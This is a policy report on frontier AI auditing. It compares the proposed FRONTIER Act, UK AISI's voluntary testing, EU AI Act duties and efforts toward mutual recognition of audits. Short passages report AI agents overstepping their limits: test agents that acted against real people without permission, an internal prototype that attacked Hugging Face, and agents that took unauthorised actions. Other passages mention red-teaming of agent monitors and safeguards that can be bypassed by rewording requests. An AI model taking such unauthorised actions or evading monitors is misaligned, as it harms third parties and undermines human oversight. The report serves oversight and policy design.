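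The second applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a gentler draft before the government saw it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. This part of the bill omits the ban on fees that depend on results and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations, which is odd because these assessors would have more influence than the annual auditors.

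The bill's test of adequacy would be hard to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 gets an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 50 gets $20 billion and fails it. Both assessors could be honest, since nobody has a reliable way to measure such a probability. If both had licences, the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

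The bill creates an opposing incentive. An assessor must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable repair that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

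Injured people could sue a licensed assessor only if they could show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because damages from one disaster could exceed everything they own. But this protection would remove a threat that helps keep other professionals careful, which makes the Under Secretary's supervision more important.

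The bill has not passed. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her co-author, Obernolte. The July text would stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new version would reportedly override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

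### What professional auditors asked for

After the Accord, two executives from established audit firms called for rules about who may audit. Desai, who runs Schellman, wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on audit quality. Auditors would declare their commercial relationships before starting and state in their reports what they had left out. She also wants requirements that smaller developers can afford.

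Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN made a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argued that a credible market would protect the public, and also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing poor work.

Both firms stand to gain from rules based on existing accreditation, which would favour firms that already hold it. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN (2026) describes itself as the leading issuer of SOC 2 reports, which assess a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Their argument is still sound, because a customer who can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one will tend to buy the cheaper one.

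Experience with security audits does not qualify a firm to judge what a model can do. A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that a developer ran the hacking test its policy requires, that the right manager signed the result and that only authorised staff could reach the weights. But the auditor might not notice problems that could make the result badly wrong, such as the model running out of tokens halfway through the test, poor prompts or answers that had leaked into the training data.

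Technical evaluators have the opposite weakness. They may be good at drawing out a model's abilities but have little practice in sampling company records or testing whether managers actually reviewed what they approved. Desai acknowledges that neither background is enough for every part of an audit. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed organisation subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for all of it. That helps only if the lead firm knows enough to recognise a subcontractor's bad work.

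### Are there enough qualified people?

*Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, found that demand for experts in responsible AI already substantially exceeded supply, and called for more investment in training.

Finding enough auditors for frontier developers alone may be manageable. If six companies each needed a full-time team of 15, the country would need 90 people. Finding 90 who are also independent would be harder, because many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained work for the developers, used to work for them or hold shares in them. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed organisations to be independent of the AI industry but leaves regulators to define independence. They could exclude most of the experts if they define it strictly, but a loose definition could let someone assess a former team's work a month after leaving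 it. A waiting period for former employees and a ban on holding shares would probably be a reasonable compromise.

The shortage of auditors is a reason to start with the largest developers rather than wait, because people are unlikely to train for a profession that has no customers.

### Would licensing protect a few firms?

Applicants under the FRONTIER Act would have to submit detailed plans of their methods, prove their staff's qualifications and show how they would keep up with new technology. Large firms can spread the cost of this over many clients, so the market may come to resemble accounting, where four firms audit most large American companies. A regulator would hesitate to put any of those four out of business, and a licence gives little protection if officials are unwilling to revoke it.

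The market for AI assessors could be even more concentrated at first. A developer's duty to hire a licensed assessor would begin one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take on a client, or 90 days after the developer grows large enough to be covered, whichever is later. If only one organisation had qualified by then, every covered developer would have to use it.

The bill's remedies include letting small specialists work as subcontractors and having the Government Accountability Office report each year on barriers to entry and threats to assessors' independence. The Federation's clearinghouse would support new firms directly. Without some control on entry, though, a developer could hire whichever firm promised the easiest audit. A few large firms under close supervision might be better than dozens that compete for clients by being lenient.

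### Can a government that promotes AI supervise its auditors?

The Commerce Department's job is to promote growth, so its officials might hesitate to license an auditor known for harsh reports. They could also punish a company that the administration dislikes by licensing only auditors hostile to that company. Nobody has issued any licences yet, so there is no evidence of either, but the White House has already intervened in CAISI's leadership.

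The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. A separate AI regulator would avoid that conflict of interest, though it might now be less independent than its designers intended. The Federation of American Scientists warns that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent commissions. The Federation therefore wants private auditors to do the technical work under federal oversight. The clearinghouse it proposes would need protection from the same political pressure.

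The government could also do the testing itself. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents vetting by CAISI and vetting by private verification organisations as two strong options. Public funding would end the auditor's dependence on its client, but CAISI would need far more staff, and the political conflict would become more direct.

The FRONTIER Act does little to protect the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's job. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and that line sets no fixed term. The office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for licensing anyone. An administration that disliked the law could therefore postpone the assessments indefinitely by licensing nobody.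 Congress could prevent this by setting a firm start date and letting developers use a provisionally approved assessor if no licensed one was available.

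## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union set expectations for developers?

Britain relies on frontier developers to cooperate with UK AISI, a well-staffed government testing body with no legal power over them. The European Union imposes duties by law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. British testers often examine a model before its release, whereas the Commission's legal authority is clearest over models that developers already offer in Europe.

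### UK AISI's place in government

UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying he created it because "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." But Parliament has not given the institute any power to require companies to submit their work for checking.

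The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, which fits the $80 million to $90 million implied by the American comparisons. Its technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that it has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

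UK AISI also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. In October 2024, UK AISI argued that state evaluators can use national security information that other testers lack. The institute also shares its findings with national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

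UK AISI's ties to GCHQ raise the same concern as the NSA's double role in the United States, since GCHQ also gathers intelligence. But the concern is smaller than it would be if GCHQ ran the tests itself, because UK AISI is a separate body and publishes much of its research.

The NCSC recently helped UK AISI deal with a failure in one of the institute's own tests. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not allow. The testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*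 (2026).

### Influence without compulsion

In return for access, UK AISI helps developers make their models more secure. Its specialists attack a model's safeguards and help the company repair them, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. In July 2026, UK AISI also reported early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own agents.

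The institute also influences how others test by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Several national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Evaluators who adopt Inspect do not have to build their own test system, and people trained on it can move easily between organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard tool. That would make tests easier to repeat, but it would not establish what score is good enough.

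Britain has also used public promises. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The promise evidently helped make these policies normal among leading developers, but the other eight companies had not kept it and faced no penalty.

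The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Parliament should not turn UK AISI into a regulator. It proposes making the institute an independent public body that improves testing methods and supports outside assessments of developers. A company is probably more willing to show an unfinished model to a body that can't fine it. Legal independence would also make it harder for a minister to suppress an awkward finding.

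Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, propose a different addition, in which UK AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. Britain would then have a list of recognised assessors, which frontier AI still lacks. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's current remit as a research body and would need a political decision.

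### The promises and setbacks of autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. He said these should secure transparency, access and safe development (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). He promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way.

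The Foreign Secretary added a little detail the next day, calling for rigorous testing and "a system of assurance around model development" in the *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026). The address also says governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing, and the companies should follow through on their offer to let them. The prime minister's office said it expected full visibility of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026).

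On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but UK AISI had said in a letter that Anthropic was giving no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

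On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said he was confident about access but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out its plans for technical best practice the same day in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. The institute is especially concerned about risks that now appear during development. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal prototype showed that a test shortly before release comes too late for those risks.

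UK AISI therefore proposes to develop new technical practices and controls with developers, other governments and technical bodies such as CAISI. It explicitly does not seek to mandate requirements. Successful practices "could later inform formal technical standards", so developers would try a control before a committee wrote it into a standard. This resembles NIST's route from guidance to standards, except that UK AISI can draw on what it learns inside several companies.

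The changes UK AISI made after its own incident suggest controls that an auditor could check, such as whether a developer limits its agents' internet access and whether someone watches them as they run. Good monitoring is harder to specify. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. If a standard simply required monitoring, a developer could therefore meet it easily with a monitor that misses most bad behaviour.

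Britain may also make some reporting compulsory. Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious cases can be reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* points out that much depends on which organisations the duty covers and how the law defines "frontier". If the duty covered only British operators of essential services, an American developer whose agent caused an incident might not have to report it.

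### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest model duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models or have a similar impact. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one and has no revenue test. A developer whose model passes the threshold may argue that it should not be classified this way, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it.

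Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four main duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The expectation that developers hire an outside evaluator comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

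Under that chapter, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They set their own limits for acceptable risk and explain them to the Commission. A developer can therefore choose a lenient limit, as under the Illinois act, but the Commission can challenge the developer's reasoning.

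The Code also deals with models that a company uses only internally, as do the laws of California and New York. In a recent example from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

### External evaluators and two ways round them

With two exceptions, a developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. It must give the evaluators the access, information and time they need.

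The first applies if, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. This means evaluators don't have to repeat their work for every minor update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a small change in the model's tools can matter more than its benchmark scores suggest. ChatGPT Agent's flaws, for example, were in the product around the model.

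A developer is also excused if it searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a reasonable search. A developer that opened such a call four weeks before launch could hardly claim to have searched early, because the call would close on launch day. A developer that searches properly and finds nobody may still release its model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this exception could matter a good deal.

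In either case, the developer has to justify the absence of an outside evaluator in the Model Report it sends the Commission about the model's risks. If it used evaluators, it includes any reports they produced and explains why it chose them. The developer still selects the evaluator, as it does almost everywhere else.

Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. They agree not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the Code's conditions. This could help a university researcher who finds a serious flaw and fears a lawsuit for breaking the company's terms of use.

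None of this is a full audit of the company. The Code does require that a company's board, or a similar body, receive assurance about how the company manages risk, but an employee can provide it, with outside assurance only "as appropriate". In Illinois, by contrast, auditors must examine a company's compliance but need not test the model themselves.

### The Commission's powers and their use so far

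The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before asking for access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

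If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses to give the Commission access for an evaluation commits an offence.

EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million for either company. A developer can challenge an EU fine before the Court of Justice.

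The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the fines did. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission has so far mostly prepared to use this authority. In July 2025, it published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, and on 1 August it approved the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. It set rules for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. It also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing for risks including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. These steps give it the means to examine a developer, but it is hard to predict from them how strictly it will use its fining powers, which were only four months old in early December 2026.

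Politics could make the European Commission cautious. Before the UN meeting in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Most of the developers the Commission might fine are American, and CAISI's official tasks include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

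### Cooperation or legal duty

| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access | Nobody; UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements | The Commission, for models under the AI Act | No federal tester; in Illinois, the developer's own auditor from 2028 |
| Who writes the criteria | UK AISI and developers, as best practice | EU legislators write the duties, outside experts the Code, and developers their own risk limits | The NSA sets a secret hacking threshold, NIST writes voluntary guidance, and developers write their own frameworks |
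| What is published | UK AISI's research and selected test results | Developers' summaries, where needed to manage risk; full reports go to the Commission | Frameworks and model reports under state laws; few recent CAISI results on American models |
| What follows a bad result | Advice to the developer, and warnings within government | An order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and possibly a fine | Advice from CAISI; possibly export controls, or state fines for breaking a framework |

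If UK AISI found, a week before launch, that users could get past a model's biological weapons safeguards by rewording their requests, it would tell the developer. The developer could then fix the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead. It would have the same choice if CAISI found the problem, unless other American officials stepped in.

In Europe, a developer that had signed the Code would have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable and describe the evidence in its report. But the report is due only around the time of release, or in some circumstances slightly later. By the time the Commission had read it, asked questions and arranged its own test, customers could have been using the model for weeks. An order from the Commission might be much harder to ignore than UK AISI's advice, but it would come later.

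The best argument for the British approach is that it tests models before release, when developers can still retrain them or redesign their safeguards. Engineers who trust the testers may also tell them about problems that would never appear in a formal report. UK AISI can change its tests as soon as it learns of a new attack, without waiting for a change in the law. Other governments seem to value this. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

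However, a reckless developer can decline to cooperate, and the September interruption suggests that a willing one may also stop sharing if the US government asks. A British law would only partly solve these problems. Parliament could require access to models that companies sell in Britain, but a developer might delay its British launch, and US export controls could forbid it to send an unreleased model abroad.

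European law gives developers a reason to cooperate even when the results are likely to embarrass them. Few would want to give up the European market, and a fine based on worldwide turnover is large enough to matter even to the richest. The Commission can also demand evidence that it doesn't have the staff to produce itself, such as the full records behind a claim that a model is safe, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

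The AI Office still needs people who can understand those records. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research funding, innovation and rules for other AI systems. A reader without experience of testing could easily accept a flawed result. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it would compete for them with developers, audit firms and UK AISI. If it can't find enough, developers may learn to write reports that satisfy every item on the Code's list without showing that their safeguards work. UK AISI's recruitment suggests that public bodies can attract these experts despite lower pay, particularly by offering early access to the most advanced models, and the AI Office would have to offer something comparable.

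## Could an audit done for one country count in another?

No government appears to have agreed yet to accept another country's audit of a frontier developer in place of its own. Governments have made some progress on how to test a model, but very little on what result is good enough. Even so, developers can already reuse some of the evidence behind an audit, such as test records and access logs.

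Developers sell the same model in many countries. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give their models to both CAISI and UK AISI before release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. If twenty governments each wanted their own full check, there would not be enough qualified people to do them all.

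### Three degrees of agreement

Countries can agree on test methods, on criteria for a good result, or on recognising each other's auditors and reports. Medicines are an example of full recognition. Since 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to rely on drug factory inspections by the authorities of every EU country, but it first had to assess each country's inspectors separately. Both sides also already had detailed and similar rules for making medicines, which frontier AI lacks.

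| Degree | What it would mean for a hacking test | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Two laboratories use comparable tasks, tools, token budgets and scoring | A common guide to automated tests; work on agents has begun |
| Shared criteria | Both countries require the same safeguards above a stated success rate | General pledges, no common limits |
| Mutual recognition | One country accepts a report by an auditor that the other approved | None for frontier audits |

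The nearest thing to recognition of foreign audits is an agreement that Britain and Canada announced on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" and wide use of appropriate AI security practices. They will also explore coordinated evaluations. But the announcement sets no dates, and a country could recognise a practice without accepting a foreign auditor's report.

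### The network of government institutes

Most of the work on shared methods happens in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to a UK government press release, the members renamed it after talks in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator.

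When the network changed its name, it also narrowed its purpose, and members now concentrate on the science of measurement. This focus probably makes it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. It also lets the network avoid the harder question of how much risk to accept.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint tests that the network has published, and found none after July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A larger exercise in February 2025 covered hacking and how models behave in different languages. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, and the United States did not take part.

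*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the language test, in which participants tried two open models in English and nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They looked at whether the safeguards worked, how good the refusals were, and how well other AI models could grade the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grades did not always match those of human reviewers. The participants concluded that such tests need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the grading model and clearer guidelines for human graders.

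When two countries compare audit results, errors by the grading model can mislead them. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both English and Kiswahili. If the grading model catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 70% in Kiswahili, the reported unsafe rates will be 9% and 7%. The tested model will look safer in Kiswahili only because the grading model missed more of its unsafe answers in that language.

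Singapore's institute led the part of the agent test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking. For fraud and leaks, the participants tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two others as judges, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). They were more interested in problems of method than in the scores, because agent testing was so new. Human reviewers then graded the agents' behaviour, but they could see the judge models' verdicts. This saves time, but reviewers who see a verdict are more likely to agree with it, so the human grades are a weaker check than if the reviewers had not seen the verdicts.

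*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also distinguishes institutes by who designed the test and whether they ran the models themselves. This distinction matters more for recognition than the number of countries taking part. An institute that translates questions and grades answers has helped check the scoring but has not reproduced the test.

### What the network's guide settles

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide for outside evaluators. Individual institutes published shorter pieces alongside it. The French piece advises evaluators with small budgets to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and to start with light tests. The Singaporean piece explains how to test a whole system rather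 than the model alone.

The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls for evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and the same grader whenever they compare results. But it allows them to vary the prompts and settings that produce the answers, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Two laboratories could therefore follow the guide and still get different scores for the same model.

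Something like this may explain the two slightly different scores that GLM-5.2 got on the same hacking benchmark in July. A government that wanted to rely on another's test would need to know the prompts, tools, token budget and number of runs behind it, and would ideally repeat a sample.

Network members plan to work on agents next. Guidance on agents would be more useful to auditors of frontier developers than the first guide, because most of the incidents of 2026 involved agents using tools over long periods.

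### Promises of common criteria

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools and results.

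A standard format would help readers quickly see whether two reports had used comparable settings. The rest of the declaration is less definite and contains no risk limits or deadlines. Developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing anything.

The list of signatories is also short. Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on it, but the United States, China and the European Commission are not. Of the six companies that signed the Accord in Washington, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

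The September call by more than 20 governments for binding safety measures was more demanding. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Such a body could write common criteria, but so far no government has agreed to give it any powers.

### What an ISO certificate shows

Companies can already use certificates of compliance with formal standards across borders, though these cover something narrower than a frontier audit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Certificates normally last three years, with a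 check at least once a year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers, such as how competent their auditors must be and how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies in many countries also have arrangements to accept one another's accredited certificates, so accredited certification is the closest AI has come to mutual recognition.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2026 it and other developers disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions. A management system can meet the standard and still allow a dangerous release, so the certifier had not necessarily made a mistake.

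Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into company networks, and a manager with the proper authority accepts the risk, records the reasons and approves the launch. The developer may have followed all its procedures, and the certifier would have no common limit on hacking ability to use as grounds for overruling the manager. The developer also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so it could include its chat product and leave out the research group that trains new models.

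A frontier auditor could still use the certificate as evidence that responsibilities are clear and that staff keep records. That would save some time, but the auditor would have to test the model and judge the safeguards separately.

### The European standards

European standards could have more legal weight. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find otherwise. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Its first request mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring or lending, and covered subjects including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

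The Commission originally wanted the committee's standards by April 2025, but the first major draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only that October. The committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because that standard starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An international standard may therefore need a good deal of rewriting to satisfy one region's law.

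For frontier models, the voluntary Code of Practice stands in for a harmonised standard until one exists. The NAAIMES guide notes that the Code requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility (another team can obtain it again). An evaluator who follows the guide and keeps full records would have much of the evidence needed to meet this requirement.

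### One developer, three checks

A hypothetical American developer is large enough to be covered by the Illinois act and has signed both the safety chapter of the European Code and the Accord. In February 2028, an independent evaluator tests its new model before release. The model completes 12 of 40 simulated network attacks. The developer releases it in March, and in June gives it new tools and lets it work unsupervised for longer. In October, the Illinois auditor and the Accord auditor begin work.

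| Evidence | Illinois audit | European Code | The Accord | Reusable in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records of the February hacking test | Shows whether the developer followed its framework at release | Supports the Model Report | Shows how the model behaved before the June change | Yes, as a record of February |
| Logs of who could reach the model weights | Needed | Needed | Probably useful | Mostly |
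| The company's complete incident log | Needed | Needed | Useful | Yes, if each reader applies its own definition |
| Tests of whether the model manipulates people | Outside the audit unless the framework promises them | Needed | Not among the listed risks | No |
| The Illinois auditor's verdict on compliance | Needed | Background only | Useful to the board, but not a full review of the controls | No |
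| Classified results from the NSA | Probably unavailable | Probably unavailable | Available only if the auditor has clearance | No |

The Illinois auditor, the European Commission and the Accord auditor could all accept the February test's figure of 30% and still reach different verdicts, because they would use it for different purposes. If the developer's framework requires stronger protection for any model that completes more than a quarter of the attacks, the Illinois auditor can check whether the developer provided it. In Europe, the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable under the limits it has explained to the Commission, and the Commission may disagree. The Accord auditor would check whether the developer's controls detected and contained this ability.

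The June change limits how long the test stays useful. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. The February result would still be evidence of what managers knew when they approved the release, but it would be little guide to a model with new tools, so the Accord auditor would need a fresh test.

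The choice of auditor is less of a problem, because one independent firm with the right skills might satisfy all three, perhaps with specialists as subcontractors. But a firm that earned three fees from the same developer would have more to lose by criticising it.

Secrecy could prevent reuse even when the evidence is relevant. Illinois lets the developer keep documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, so the Illinois auditor may have nothing to pass on. The developer sends its European report to the Commission, while the Accord auditor reports to the company's board. The developer could solve much of this by agreeing in the evaluator's contract that the Illinois auditor, the Commission and the Accord auditor may all read the full test records.

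Suppose, for illustration, that each check costs $1 million, with $600,000 spent on gathering evidence and $400,000 on judging and reporting it. Three separate checks would cost $3 million. If the developer could gather all the evidence once, the total would fall to $1.8 million. If only half of the evidence were reusable, the total would be $2.4 million, a worthwhile saving of 20%.

### Secrecy, national interests and legal force

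The NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability is a serious obstacle to recognition. If the United States told France that a model had fallen below the threshold, French officials would not know how much hacking ability that allowed. Close allies can share some secrets, and Britain and Canada plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. No EU country belongs to it, so recognition that depended on classified results would probably leave the EU out.

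CAISI is tasked with working for US dominance of international standards, which creates a different problem. In February 2026, NIST reported that the consensus emerging from the San Diego talks reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members may still benefit when the American draft is good, as they did with AI 800-2. Disagreement is more likely once other governments want common limits that bind American companies. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

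The legal differences would remain even with more goodwill. If the Commission accepted an Accord audit instead of its own inquiry, it would be relying on an auditor who has no obligations to it and works under a pledge that nobody can enforce. It could reasonably treat the report as evidence and then ask its own questions.

### What the United States and China have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue is to meet next by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

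Some people had expected talks between the US and China to lay some groundwork for standards. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two countries would try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

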